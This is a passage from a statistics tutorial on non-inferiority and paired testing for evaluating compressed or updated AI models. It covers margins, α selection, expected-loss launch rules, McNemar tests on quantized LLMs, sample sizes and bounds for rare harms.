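Widening the margin after a failed test also raises the chance of approving an unsuitable classifier. Suppose the hospital starts with a margin of 2 points but will accept 3 if the classifier fails. A classifier with a true loss of 2 points then has a 35% chance of approval instead of 5%. If the hospital always chose the smallest margin at which the classifier passes, it would never reject a classifier.

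*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed versions of coding models on 542 tasks, using a margin of 3 points that the researchers chose after seeing the data. They report that every verdict in their main table stays the same for margins from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This range is narrow, so the check is less useful to a reader who would tolerate a loss of 2 or 4 points. Two of the paper's three corrected P values for non-inferiority are 0.051, so small choices in the analysis could move them across the conventional 0.05 threshold.

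The simplest safeguard is to write down both numbers before the test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, adds that a margin based on a substantive requirement, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, is easier to defend than a round number.

An evaluator who wants to choose α after seeing the data can use an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proves that if the evaluator treats 1 divided by an e-value as a P value and chooses α afterwards, the average ratio of actual to claimed error is still at most 1. These P values tend to be larger than ordinary ones, so the evaluator needs stronger evidence to reject at the same level. The evaluator also still has to fix the margin,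 because it is part of the hypothesis being tested.

### Choosing α from the costs of errors

An α of 0.05 is a convention, and nothing about the X-ray classifier makes it the right value. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose choosing the α that minimises the average of the two error rates, weighted by how serious each error is. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, writes the expected cost of errors in a form that also allows for how common good candidates are:

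expected cost = C₀ × (1 − P) × α + C₁ × P × β

For the hospital, C₀ is the cost of approving an unsuitable classifier, C₁ is the cost of rejecting an acceptable one, P is the share of candidates that are acceptable, and β is 1 minus the power. Lowering α raises β, so the total cost is lowest at an intermediate α.

The next table shows that minimum for 2,780 scans per hospital and a margin of 2 points, assuming that half of all candidates lose nothing and the other half lose exactly 2 points.

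| Cost of wrong approval ÷ cost of wrong rejection | Best α | Chance of rejecting a classifier with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.106 | 11% |
| 2.7 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.015 | 37% |

A hospital that uses α = 0.05 here is acting as if a wrong approval were 2.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If it collects 11,100 scans and keeps the same α, it is acting as if a wrong rejection were about 64 times as bad as a wrong approval. Nearly all the extra data has gone toward avoiding wrong rejections. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the best α at that sample size would be 0.0065. Mudge and colleagues object to a constant α for this reason, and *Justify Your Alpha*, a primer for psychologists, includes a method for lowering α as the sample grows.

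The best α depends on inputs that are hard to estimate. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best α is 0.015 when half of candidates are acceptable and 0.098 when 90% are. Few hospitals could say which share is closer to the truth. Aisbett thinks such difficulties explain why researchers have not widely adopted optimal levels, and suggests testing at several preset levels and attaching a different decision to each. In Aisbett's example of a diet for overweight dogs, the sponsor approaches local vets if the result is significant at 0.05, promotes the diet more widely if it is significant at 0.01, and manufactures a new product if it is significant at 0.001. The expected loss from wrong decisions may on average be lower than with an "optimal" α based on wrong assumptions, though it is not the lowest possible. The hospital could let the classifier assist radiologists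 if it passes at 0.10, and require a pass at 0.01 before letting it read any scan alone.

*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) is more sceptical. It gives the example of a study of global warming, where the harm from a false conclusion is too hard to estimate and differs from one decision to the next. Limiting the false positive rate is then a reasonable aim in itself, as it is for a published benchmark result that thousands of people will use for different purposes. This reasoning applies less to the hospital, which has one decision to make and some idea of how harmful each mistake would be. A rough ratio of those harms, stated in advance, is a better basis for α than convention when it implies a value clearly different from the conventional one.

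The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to allow for this kind of reasoning. In January 2026, it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine earlier information with new data. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a company can calibrate its criterion for success to a conventional error rate, such as a one-sided α of 0.025, or base it on benefits and risks. A blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), supports the second option but describes its treatment in the guidance as brief and generic. The agency's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), tells companies to specify their success criteria carefully and asks for the details before the trial begins.

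When the hypothesis involves a margin, all these calculations have the weakness of assigning the same penalty to every wrong approval, whether the model's performance drops by slightly more than the margin or by ten times as much.

### Meta's expected-loss rule

In October 2026, researchers at Meta proposed a criterion that does take the size of the loss into account. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) covers "neutral" launches, such as moving code to a new system or reducing computing costs, where the company wants the operational benefit and hopes users will notice nothing. The company checks whether a launch is neutral with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version.

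Alcain and colleagues call non-inferiority testing the most rigorous conventional option, but say that practitioners often abandon it. A company looking for an improvement can design its test around a fairly large effect, but the loss it would tolerate from a neutral launch is usually much smaller. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect or margin, so a margin one quarter the size of the effect needs 16 times as many users. Spotify, however, requires its "guardrail" metrics to pass non-inferiority tests with preset margins, as described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024). It plans the sample size on the assumption that the true change is zero.

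Those who abandon the test often launch a model whenever the 95% confidence interval for the effect contains zero. This rule is equivalent to testing for "no difference", so it is too lenient when data are scarce and too strict when they are plentiful. It also doesn't indicate how much harm to expect.

Alcain and colleagues replace it with the Expected Bayesian Loss (EBL). They start from a probability distribution for the true loss, given the data. If they assume no prior knowledge, this is a normal curve centred on d̂ with standard deviation SE. The EBL is the average loss over that curve, counting any gain as zero:

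EBL = (probability that d > 0) × (average d when d > 0) = SE × φ(d̂/SE) + d̂ × Φ(d̂/SE)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For an observed loss of 1 point and a standard error of 0.8, the EBL is 1.04 points. If the observed loss is zero, the EBL rises from 0.32 points with a standard error of 0.8 to 1.6 points with a standard error of 4, so a noisier test makes approval harder. A company that tolerates a margin m can count only the loss beyond it by replacing d̂ with d̂ − m in the formula. A 2-point margin reduces the EBL in the first example from 1.04 to 0.04 points.

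The policy has two thresholds. The company blocks a launch if the EBL is above the higher threshold, sends the launch for review if the EBL is between the two, and otherwise goes ahead. To set the thresholds, Alcain and colleagues used 17 past experiments, of which an expert committee had launched 14 and blocked three. A blocking threshold of 1% relative degradation in the metric reproduced all 17 decisions. They then left out each experiment in turn, set the threshold using the other 16, and used it to classify the one left out. These classifications matched the committee's decisions for all 14 launches and two of the three blocked experiments.

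This is thin evidence, because two out of three is compatible with almost any success rate and the committee's decisions do not prove which launches did harm. A simpler rule, which blocks a launch if the probability of any loss exceeds 80%, did equally well. Alcain and colleagues attribute the tie to the similar precision of the experiments, whose standard errors differed by less than a factor of two. They rightly say that the rules would diverge with more varied data, but we cannot tell from these 17 experiments which would then do better. EBL agreed with the experts more often about which cases needed review (over 95%, against under 80% for a rule based on the confidence bound), but the researchers had set the review threshold in consultation with the same experts.

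The next table compares three rules on the X-ray classifier. Each cell gives the chance of approving a classifier with no loss, then the chance of approving one with a true loss of 2 points. The EBL rule approves if the EBL, without a margin, is at most 1 accuracy point, and there is no review band.

| Scans per hospital | Interval contains zero | EBL at most 1 point | Non-inferiority (m = 2, α = 0.05) |
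|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% / 92% | 35% / 20% | 12% / 5% |
| 1,000 | 95% / 68% | 71% / 18% | 44% / 5% |
| 2,780 | 95% / 29% | 88% / 10% | 80% / 5% |
| 11,100 | 95% / 0.1% | 99% / 0.6% | over 99.9% / 5% |

EBL clearly improves on the interval rule in small samples. At the three smaller sample sizes, it also approves more good classifiers than the non-inferiority test, but it makes more wrong approvals. At 2,780 scans, it is equivalent to a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin and an α of about 0.10. At 1,000 scans, the equivalent α is 0.18. Alcain and colleagues show how to calculate such error rates for any threshold, but the threshold does not keep them constant across sample sizes.

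With very large samples, EBL approves losses below 1 point and blocks larger ones, while the non-inferiority test approves losses up to 2 points. Alcain and colleagues criticise the confidence-bound rule for allowing clear regressions when the standard error is small, but they had tuned that rule's limit to match past decisions. If a precisely measured loss of 1.8 points is unacceptable, the company's margin of 2 points is too wide.

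In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) simulated an expected-loss rule for ordinary A/B tests that checks the data continuously and stops once the expected loss is small. When a change had no effect, the rule shipped it about half the time. The rule gave the lowest average regret when shipping such a change carried no penalty, but a stricter rule did better once the penalty reached about 2% of a typical real effect. Shipping changes with no effect is less of a problem in neutral launches, where the company wants a change that doesn't affect users. Schultzberg and Frånberg's other objection, that such rules don't guarantee a limit on errors, still applies.

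EBL suits a company that makes hundreds of small, reversible launches and cares about the total loss across them. The company can weigh the expected loss directly against the money a launch saves, which it cannot do with a pass or fail result. EBL is less suitable for the hospital because it does not distinguish a near-certain loss of 0.4 points from a 2% chance of losing 20, which both give an expected loss of 0.4. A hospital that has a duty to its patients to limit the risk of a large loss needs a fixed margin and α. Schultzberg and colleagues also point out that a company with many teams running experiments cannot give each one an expert in decision theory, which is a practical reason to keep using hypothesis tests.

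## Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions

The two hospitals in the X-ray example had different patients, so each accuracy figure had its own sampling error. If the developer releases a new version of the classifier, a hospital can run both versions on the same scans. Developers of language models routinely make this kind of comparison after fine-tuning a model (training it further) or quantizing it (storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and often time). Two versions of one model tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a test that happens to include many hard questions lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference between them.

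### The two-by-two table

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed versions of several open language models with the originals on six benchmarks. One of the models was Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows its results on all 25,282 questions before and after quantization, which stored its weights in 4 bits instead of 16.

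| | 4-bit version right | 4-bit version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 8,912 | 1,816 |
| Original wrong | 1,378 | 13,176 |

The two versions agree on most questions, and those questions add nothing to the difference in accuracy. Let b be the number that only the original gets right (1,816), c the number that only the new version gets right (1,378), and n the total. The observed loss is

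d̂ = (b − c) / n = 438 / 25,282 = 1.73 points

The discordance rate, r, is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, (b + c)/n, which is 12.6% here.

To find the standard error, score each question 1 if the new version loses it, −1 if the new version gains it, and 0 otherwise. The average score is d̂. The average squared score is r, because 1 and −1 both square to 1. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

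SE = √[ (r − d̂²) / n ]

This gives 0.22 points. The earlier formula for separate samples would give 0.44, so a test with different questions for each version would need almost four times as many questions per version to be equally precise.

The standard error depends on how much the two versions' mistakes overlap, as well as on their accuracies. Suppose the old X-ray classifier reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly and the new one 880. If the new version repeats all the old mistakes and adds 20, the discordance rate is 2% and the standard error is 0.44 points. If the two versions never fail on the same scan, the rate is 22% and the standard error is 1.48 points, slightly more than the 1.40 points for separate samples. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a developer publishes only "90% before, 88% after".

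### Testing for any loss at all

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of the test for paired results that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Under the null hypothesis, the two versions of the model are equally accurate, so each discordant question is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The P value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses.

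One experiment left the 8B model's weights alone but stored its key-value cache, the intermediate results it keeps while reading and writing text, in 8 bits. The model then got 1,241 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 1,042 right that it had previously missed. Its accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but a fair coin tossed 2,283 times would land heads 1,241 or more times with a probability of about 0.00002. The same change to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lowered accuracy by 0.29 points on 20,282 questions, with a P value of 0.025. Treating the larger model's accuracies before and after the change as independent would have given a P value of about 0.28, and the loss would have looked like noise.

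Kübler and colleagues also tried four things that in theory should not affect the 8B model's answers: running the same command again, switching to different serving software, using one processor instead of eight, and moving to an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers still changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, even though random word choice was turned off. Computers round numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. Losses and gains were nearly balanced in all four cases, and the test flagged none of them.

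Reasoning models need a different procedure because developers usually run them several times per question, with some randomness in word choice. Kübler and colleagues average each version's scores on each question, because counting every repeat as a new question would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They then randomly swap the two versions' averages within each question and count how often the shuffled data show a loss at least as large as the real one.

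### Combining several benchmarks

The six benchmarks range from 541 questions to 12,032, and Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine them:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once. Every question has equal weight, and the test has the most power when the damage is spread evenly.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest loss relative to its sampling error and compares it with the largest that simulated coin tosses produce. It works best when only one benchmark suffers.
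- Fisher's method calculates a P value for each benchmark and combines them as −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms. Its power in simulations was usually between that of the other two.

They flag a model if any of the three P values is below 0.05. That could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, although the increase was smaller in their simulations.

The choice of test affected the result for a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights. It lost 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a P value of 0.21. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got 17 questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and 4 right that the original had missed. The other two tests gave P values of about 0.013.

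### The same results with a 2-point margin

Kübler and colleagues test for any loss, however small. Their published counts can also be used to check whether each loss is tolerable. The last two columns of the table, which are not from their paper, apply a 2-point margin to these counts, with α = 0.05 for both the non-inferiority test and the harm-detection test. Losses, standard errors and bounds are in percentage points.

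| Version | Loss d̂ | SE | P value for "no loss" (pooled) | Lower and upper 95% bounds | Result with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, run again unchanged | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.63 | −0.14, 0.10 | Acceptable |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.60 | −0.35, 0.26 | Acceptable |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.05, 0.52 | Acceptable |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.00002 | 0.48, 1.10 | Acceptable |
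| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.00001 | 0.53, 1.20 | Acceptable |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 0.22 | below 0.00001 | 1.37, 2.10 | Inconclusive |
| Llama 8B base model, half the weights removed | 2.59 | 0.29 | below 0.00001 | 2.12, 3.07 | Unacceptable |

Five of the seven versions have a statistically significant loss, and three of those five pass. The 8-bit cache almost certainly makes the 8B model worse, but an evaluator who tolerates a 2-point loss can be confident that the true loss is smaller. The 4-bit 8B model also lost less than 2 points in the test, but it does not pass because a true loss of slightly more than 2 points is still plausible.

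A null hypothesis of zero loss makes sense for a software change that should not change the model's answers, because any real loss suggests a bug. Kübler and colleagues also recommend their tests for this purpose. But someone who quantizes a model usually accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for higher speed or lower memory use. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a compressed model can still be useful after such a loss.

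McNemar's coin-toss calculation does not carry over directly to a non-zero margin. If the true loss is 2 points, losses outnumber gains, and the ratio between them depends on the discordance rate. Evaluators can use the confidence bound above or, with smaller samples, a paired score test, as *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* does. The 4-bit version of that study's smallest model had a solve rate 3.3 points lower than the 16-bit version on the 542 tasks. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.142), but the 4-bit version did not pass because the 90% interval for the loss, 0.9 to 5.7 points, extended beyond the study's 3-point margin.

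A model that passes on the pooled questions may not pass on every benchmark. On the 5,000 competition maths problems in Kübler and colleagues' set, the 8B model lost 2.0 points with the 8-bit cache, with an upper bound of 2.9. With the 4-bit version it lost 4.0 points, with a lower bound of 3.0, so this loss was clearly above 2 points even though the overall result for the 4-bit version was inconclusive.

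### How many questions a paired test needs

For a paired non-inferiority test, the discordance rate replaces the accuracy terms in the earlier sample-size formula:

n = (z(1−α) + z(power))² × (r − d²) / (m − d)²

Suppose the hospital expects the new version of its classifier to be as accurate as the old one, with only one of the two correct on 5% of scans. With a 2-point margin, α = 0.05 and 80% power, it needs 6.18 × 0.05 / 0.0004, or about 773 scans. Separate samples would require 2,780 scans for each version. The saving per version would vanish at a discordance rate of 18%, the rate expected for two classifiers with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors. If the hospital expects a true loss of 1 point, it needs about 3,090 scans even with pairing.

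Evaluators rarely know the discordance rate in advance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used public records of individual answers to estimate typical rates from 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The models had 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table uses each benchmark's median rate and assumes a 2-point margin, α = 0.05, 80% power and no true difference.

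| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Questions for non-inferiority | Questions for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| BBH | 4.4% | 681 | 940 |
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 695 | 960 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.9% | 1,218 | 1,690 |
| WinoGrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 |
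| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| MATH | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 |

The figures in the third column are too low for testing equivalence, although Singh presents them as requirements for it. An evaluator can declare equivalence only after rejecting both one-sided null hypotheses, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* sets out, and Singh's formula allows for only one. With these counts, each test has an 80% chance of rejecting its null hypothesis, but the chance that both will is only about 60%. The last column gives the counts that raise this chance to 80%, which are about 1.39 times as large. Singh's figures are correct for a non-inferiority test, which is what most users of a compressed model need, since a gain in performance is rarely a problem for them.

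Harder benchmarks do not necessarily need more questions. The models in Singh's data scored lower on GPQA than on MMLU, yet GPQA needs about a third as many questions because compression changes fewer of its results. Some benchmarks have too few questions. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, had 541 in Kübler and colleagues' experiments, fewer than the 800 needed at the typical discordance rate.

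The medians are only a starting point, because rates vary between pairs of models. In a quarter of the GSM8K comparisons, the rate was high enough to require at least 3,068 questions instead of 1,184. Singh's figures rest on only five comparisons for MMLU-Pro and eight for IFEval. A developer can measure the rate in a small pilot on the two versions and put it into the formula.

### An audit of published claims

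Singh also examined whether published claims that a compressed model matches its original were based on enough test questions. The claims came from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Singh set the selection rules and a 2-point margin before calculating any results, and 16 of the 17 claims collected met the rules.

None of the 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten relied on words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. Singh could not assess five of the claims numerically. Four lacked information such as the number of questions or the original model's score, and one concerned image captions, which receive graded scores instead of being marked right or wrong.

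Ten of the remaining 11 evaluations had enough questions for a 2-point margin, and even for a 1-point margin. The exception was the evaluation in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used quantization method. It used 1,838 questions, while Singh estimated that it needed 2,010, with a plausible range of 1,364 to 4,328 depending on the discordance rate. For a claim of two-sided equivalence, the bottom of that range rises to about 1,890, which is more than the paper used.

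A shortage of questions was therefore not the main problem. An evaluation with enough questions can still fail a non-inferiority test. Outsiders could not run that test here because no source had released individual answers for the tasks its claim concerned, so Singh had to estimate every discordance rate from other models. The audit is also small, and its single author used language models to extract the details of each claim and reconciled their disagreements by hand. It does not show that any of the claims is false.

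For ten days during the audit, Singh's published count of undersized evaluations was four, because Singh had taken each source's margin to be the largest loss it reported. Singh withdrew the figure because a loss measured in a test is not a tolerance that anyone chose beforehand.

Singh proposes that developers state a margin, run a paired test against it, report the discordance rate next to the change in accuracy, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the individual answers. Singh's software package, flipeval, supports this kind of analysis. Kübler and colleagues provide a script for the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular program for running benchmarks. The script tests the null hypothesis of zero loss, but it also reports the standard error of the difference, so an evaluator can add a margin by hand.

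### What a pass applies to

A paired test compares two particular models under one set of conditions. Singh compared two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh gave both methods the same sample, then repeated the comparison with four new samples from the same source. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. If one compressed file passes a paired test, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next file produced by the same method would pass, because the standard error accounts for the choice of test questions but not the choice of compression text.

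The scoring software also has to stay the same. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's text, the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the two versions are scored differently, the comparison could hide a large loss or show one that didn't happen.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

The discordance rate became a popular measure of compression damage after Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, that many answers can change even when accuracy barely does. They called changes from right to wrong or wrong to right "flips". Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Singh's collection includes 145 comparisons in which accuracy did not change, but individual results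 differed in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, out of 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong.

Losses and gains can balance because models are usually less sure of their wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues found that the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices was smaller when the first choice was wrong. Compression can therefore change a wrong answer more easily than a right one. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU but only 5.0% of the right ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers become right, so the gains and losses roughly offset each other.

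Dutta and colleagues described accuracy differences of up to 2% as negligible and flip rates of 5% or more as potentially significant. Kübler and colleagues tried both figures as rules for detecting damage. The 2% rule missed the 0.79-point loss from the 8-bit cache. The 5% rule caught it, with a flip rate of 9.0%, but also flagged the FP8 version of the same model, which had a flip rate of 8.7% and no loss of accuracy. The observed loss is the share of questions that flip from right to wrong minus the share that flip from wrong to right, so a high flip rate alone does not show that a model has become less accurate. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) therefore counts the two kinds of flip separately, in coding and tool use as well as multiple-choice questions.

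The 2% rule is closer to a tolerance margin, but as Kübler and colleagues point out, it ignores sampling error. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) relies on sampling error alone, calling compression "task-lossless" if accuracy stays within natural sampling variance. Like the threshold that Nguyen and colleagues used to sort datasets, this standard allows a larger loss when there are fewer questions.

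Flips still matter to someone who wants a replacement that behaves like the original. In Dutta and colleagues' tests of open-ended conversation, an automated judge rated models with many flips lower, even when their benchmark accuracy had barely changed. A hospital might care if a new classifier missed tumours that the old one found, even if it found just as many that the old one had missed. The hospital could set a separate limit on the share of scans whose classification changes from right to wrong.

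A paired test also measures only the behaviour its questions cover. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked 51 combinations of small model and compression format. In nine of them, a score for text quality rose or fell by less than 2 points while the share of harmful requests the model refused dropped by between 12 and 68 points. The largest drop was in a version whose quality score had risen by 8.5 points. Automated judges decided what counted as a refusal, but relabelling by a second judge left all nine classifications unchanged. An evaluator who applied a 2-point limit to the quality score alone would have approved all of these models.

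## What the margin is measured on

A margin of 2 percentage points may suit a quality score, but it is far too loose for a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.5% of a certain kind of request, or 5 in every 1,000. If its developer compresses the model and allows the harmful-answer rate to rise by 2 points, the new version may give 25 per 1,000, five times as many. Neither a stricter α nor a larger sample would rule out that increase.

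### Differences, ratios and fixed limits

An absolute margin limits the difference between two rates, as in the earlier X-ray examples. A relative margin limits their ratio. If the ratio can be at most 1.5, a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% could rise to 0.75%, and a rate of 10% could rise to 15%. A fixed limit requires the new version's rate to stay below, say, 1%, regardless of the reference. For accuracy, the fixed limit is a minimum, such as 85%.

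An absolute margin makes sense when each extra failure does the same damage. If users send the chatbot 100,000 such requests a day, a 2-point margin allows up to 2,000 more harmful answers a day, whatever the old rate was. A relative margin keeps the new version's performance close to the old one's, so it suits rare harms. The evaluator has to state which outcome it applies to, because when the X-ray classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, accuracy drops by 2.2% in relative terms while errors rise by 20%. A fixed limit protects users even if the old version was poor, but an 85% floor would let a classifier fall from 99% to 86%. An evaluator can require both a fixed limit and a relative margin.

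The same data can pass on one scale and fail on another. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, give a hypothetical example with 400 patients in each group. Treatment fails in 20 patients on the standard antibiotic (5%) and 24 on the new one (6%). The investigators had said that a rise from 5% to 10% would be unacceptable. At their α of 0.025, the new antibiotic clearly passes if that margin is expressed as a difference of 5 percentage points (P = 0.007), but fails if it is expressed as a ratio of 2 (P = 0.041). The data are compatible with, for example, true failure rates of 3% and 7%, which differ by less than 5 points but by more than a factor of two.

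The scale also affects the sample size. White and colleagues calculate that the trial would need 800 patients in total if the margin is a difference and 1,664 if it is a ratio. For the chatbot, suppose the true rate of harmful answers stays at 0.5%, with α = 0.05 and 80% power. The usual formulas then give about 2,460 prompts per version for an absolute margin of 0.5 points and 5,120 for a ratio of 2, although both margins put the limit at 1%. For the 2-point margin, the formula gives only 154 prompts per version, and the developer would expect less than one harmful answer from them.

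A fixed limit often takes the fewest prompts to test because it needs no second estimate. Finding no harmful responses to 299 prompts is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but by Kaur's calculations, detecting that a new model has half that rate takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

### When nothing goes wrong in the test

With rare harms, the test may produce no failures at all. The earlier formula for the standard error then gives zero, which would imply that the harm never happens. A better bound comes from asking how high the true failure rate p could be before a clean result became surprising. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound:

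p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No failures in 100 trials gives an upper bound of about 3%, no failures in 520 gives 0.57%, and no failures in 2,100 gives 0.14%.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since 3/n is the highest plausible rate, not an estimate. The rule is also of little use when some failures would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. Finding no liver problems would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000, but the researchers expected about 16 cases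 in such a population regardless of the drug, so they added comparison groups.

A rule that allows no failures often rejects good models. To show that the chatbot's harmful-answer rate is below 0.5%, the developer needs 598 prompts without a harmful answer. A version with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this test only 55% of the time. A plan that allows one failure in 947 prompts is just as unlikely to pass a model with a true rate of 0.5%, but it passes the better version 76% of the time. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because extending the test after the first failure would raise the chance of passing an unsuitable model.

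The formula assumes that trials are independent, but benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. When an expert sends a model 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

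The unit of measurement also matters. Anthropic reported four flagged prompts out of 328 for its Claude 2 model, which Kaur converts to a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive answers, so a margin might be set on the rate of harmful answers, but it could not be checked against this result.

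### Letting the margin vary with the reference rate

An evaluator may have to set a margin before knowing the reference rate accurately. In a trial of shorter treatment with an anti-clotting drug after heart stents, fewer patients in the standard group had complications than the investigators expected. The result met the absolute margin but was consistent with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators did not conclude non-inferiority. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in noninferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to argue that a single margin is not enough. It proposes a non-inferiority frontier, a curve fixed in advance that gives the highest acceptable rate for each possible reference rate.

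The simplest frontier is an absolute margin, which allows the same rise in error rate at every reference rate. A relative margin gives a steeper frontier because the allowed rise grows with the reference rate. Quartagno and colleagues add a third frontier, which converts each rate p to arcsin(√p) and allows a constant difference on that scale. The sampling error of the converted rate depends only on the sample size, so the test keeps roughly the same power whatever the reference rate turns out to be. The table shows the highest acceptable error rate under the three frontiers, all of which allow a rise from 10% to 12%.

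| Reference error rate | Fixed difference (2 points) | Fixed ratio (1.2) | Arcsine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 7% | 6% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 20% | 22% | 24% | 22.6% |

The arcsine frontier is a compromise between the other two. Its stable power is statistically convenient, but that is no reason to think users would accept a rise from 0.5% to 1.1%.

This choice arose in OVIVA, a trial comparing oral with intravenous antibiotics. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on intravenous antibiotics and would have accepted up to 10% on oral ones. Partway through, the failure rate in both groups combined was 12.5%. Keeping the difference of 5 percentage points would have put the limit at 17.5%, and keeping the ratio of two to one would have put it at 25%. The investigators chose 20%, close to the 19.5% that the arcsine frontier gives,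 and the trial's oversight committees agreed.

White and colleagues would rather have clinicians pick several points on the curve and join them smoothly. In their example, the highest acceptable failure rate is 4% when the reference rate is 1%, 10% when it is 5%, and 16% when it is 9%. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* (Quartagno, Chan and colleagues, 2023) did this for a trial of HIV treatment in children, with margins of 5 percentage points at a reference rate of 1%, 8 points at 5%, and 10 points at 9% or more.

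Using the observed reference rate to set the margin raises the chance of a wrong pass. If the reference group does badly by chance, the new treatment's loss looks smaller and the margin set by the frontier is larger. White and colleagues reduce α from 2.5% to 0.75% whenever the margin changes, but the type I error rate still reaches 4.7% at some reference rates. A hospital with years of records on its old classifier would have less of this problem because it already knows the reference rate precisely.

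### What an average hides

All these margins apply to an overall rate, in which every failure counts equally. Suppose 40 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a tumour. A 2-point loss of accuracy means 20 more errors, and all 20 could be missed tumours. The classifier would then miss half of all tumours in addition to those it missed before, yet remain within the margin. The hospital can set a separate margin for tumours, or for any other subgroup it can name, but other concentrations of failure are harder to anticipate.

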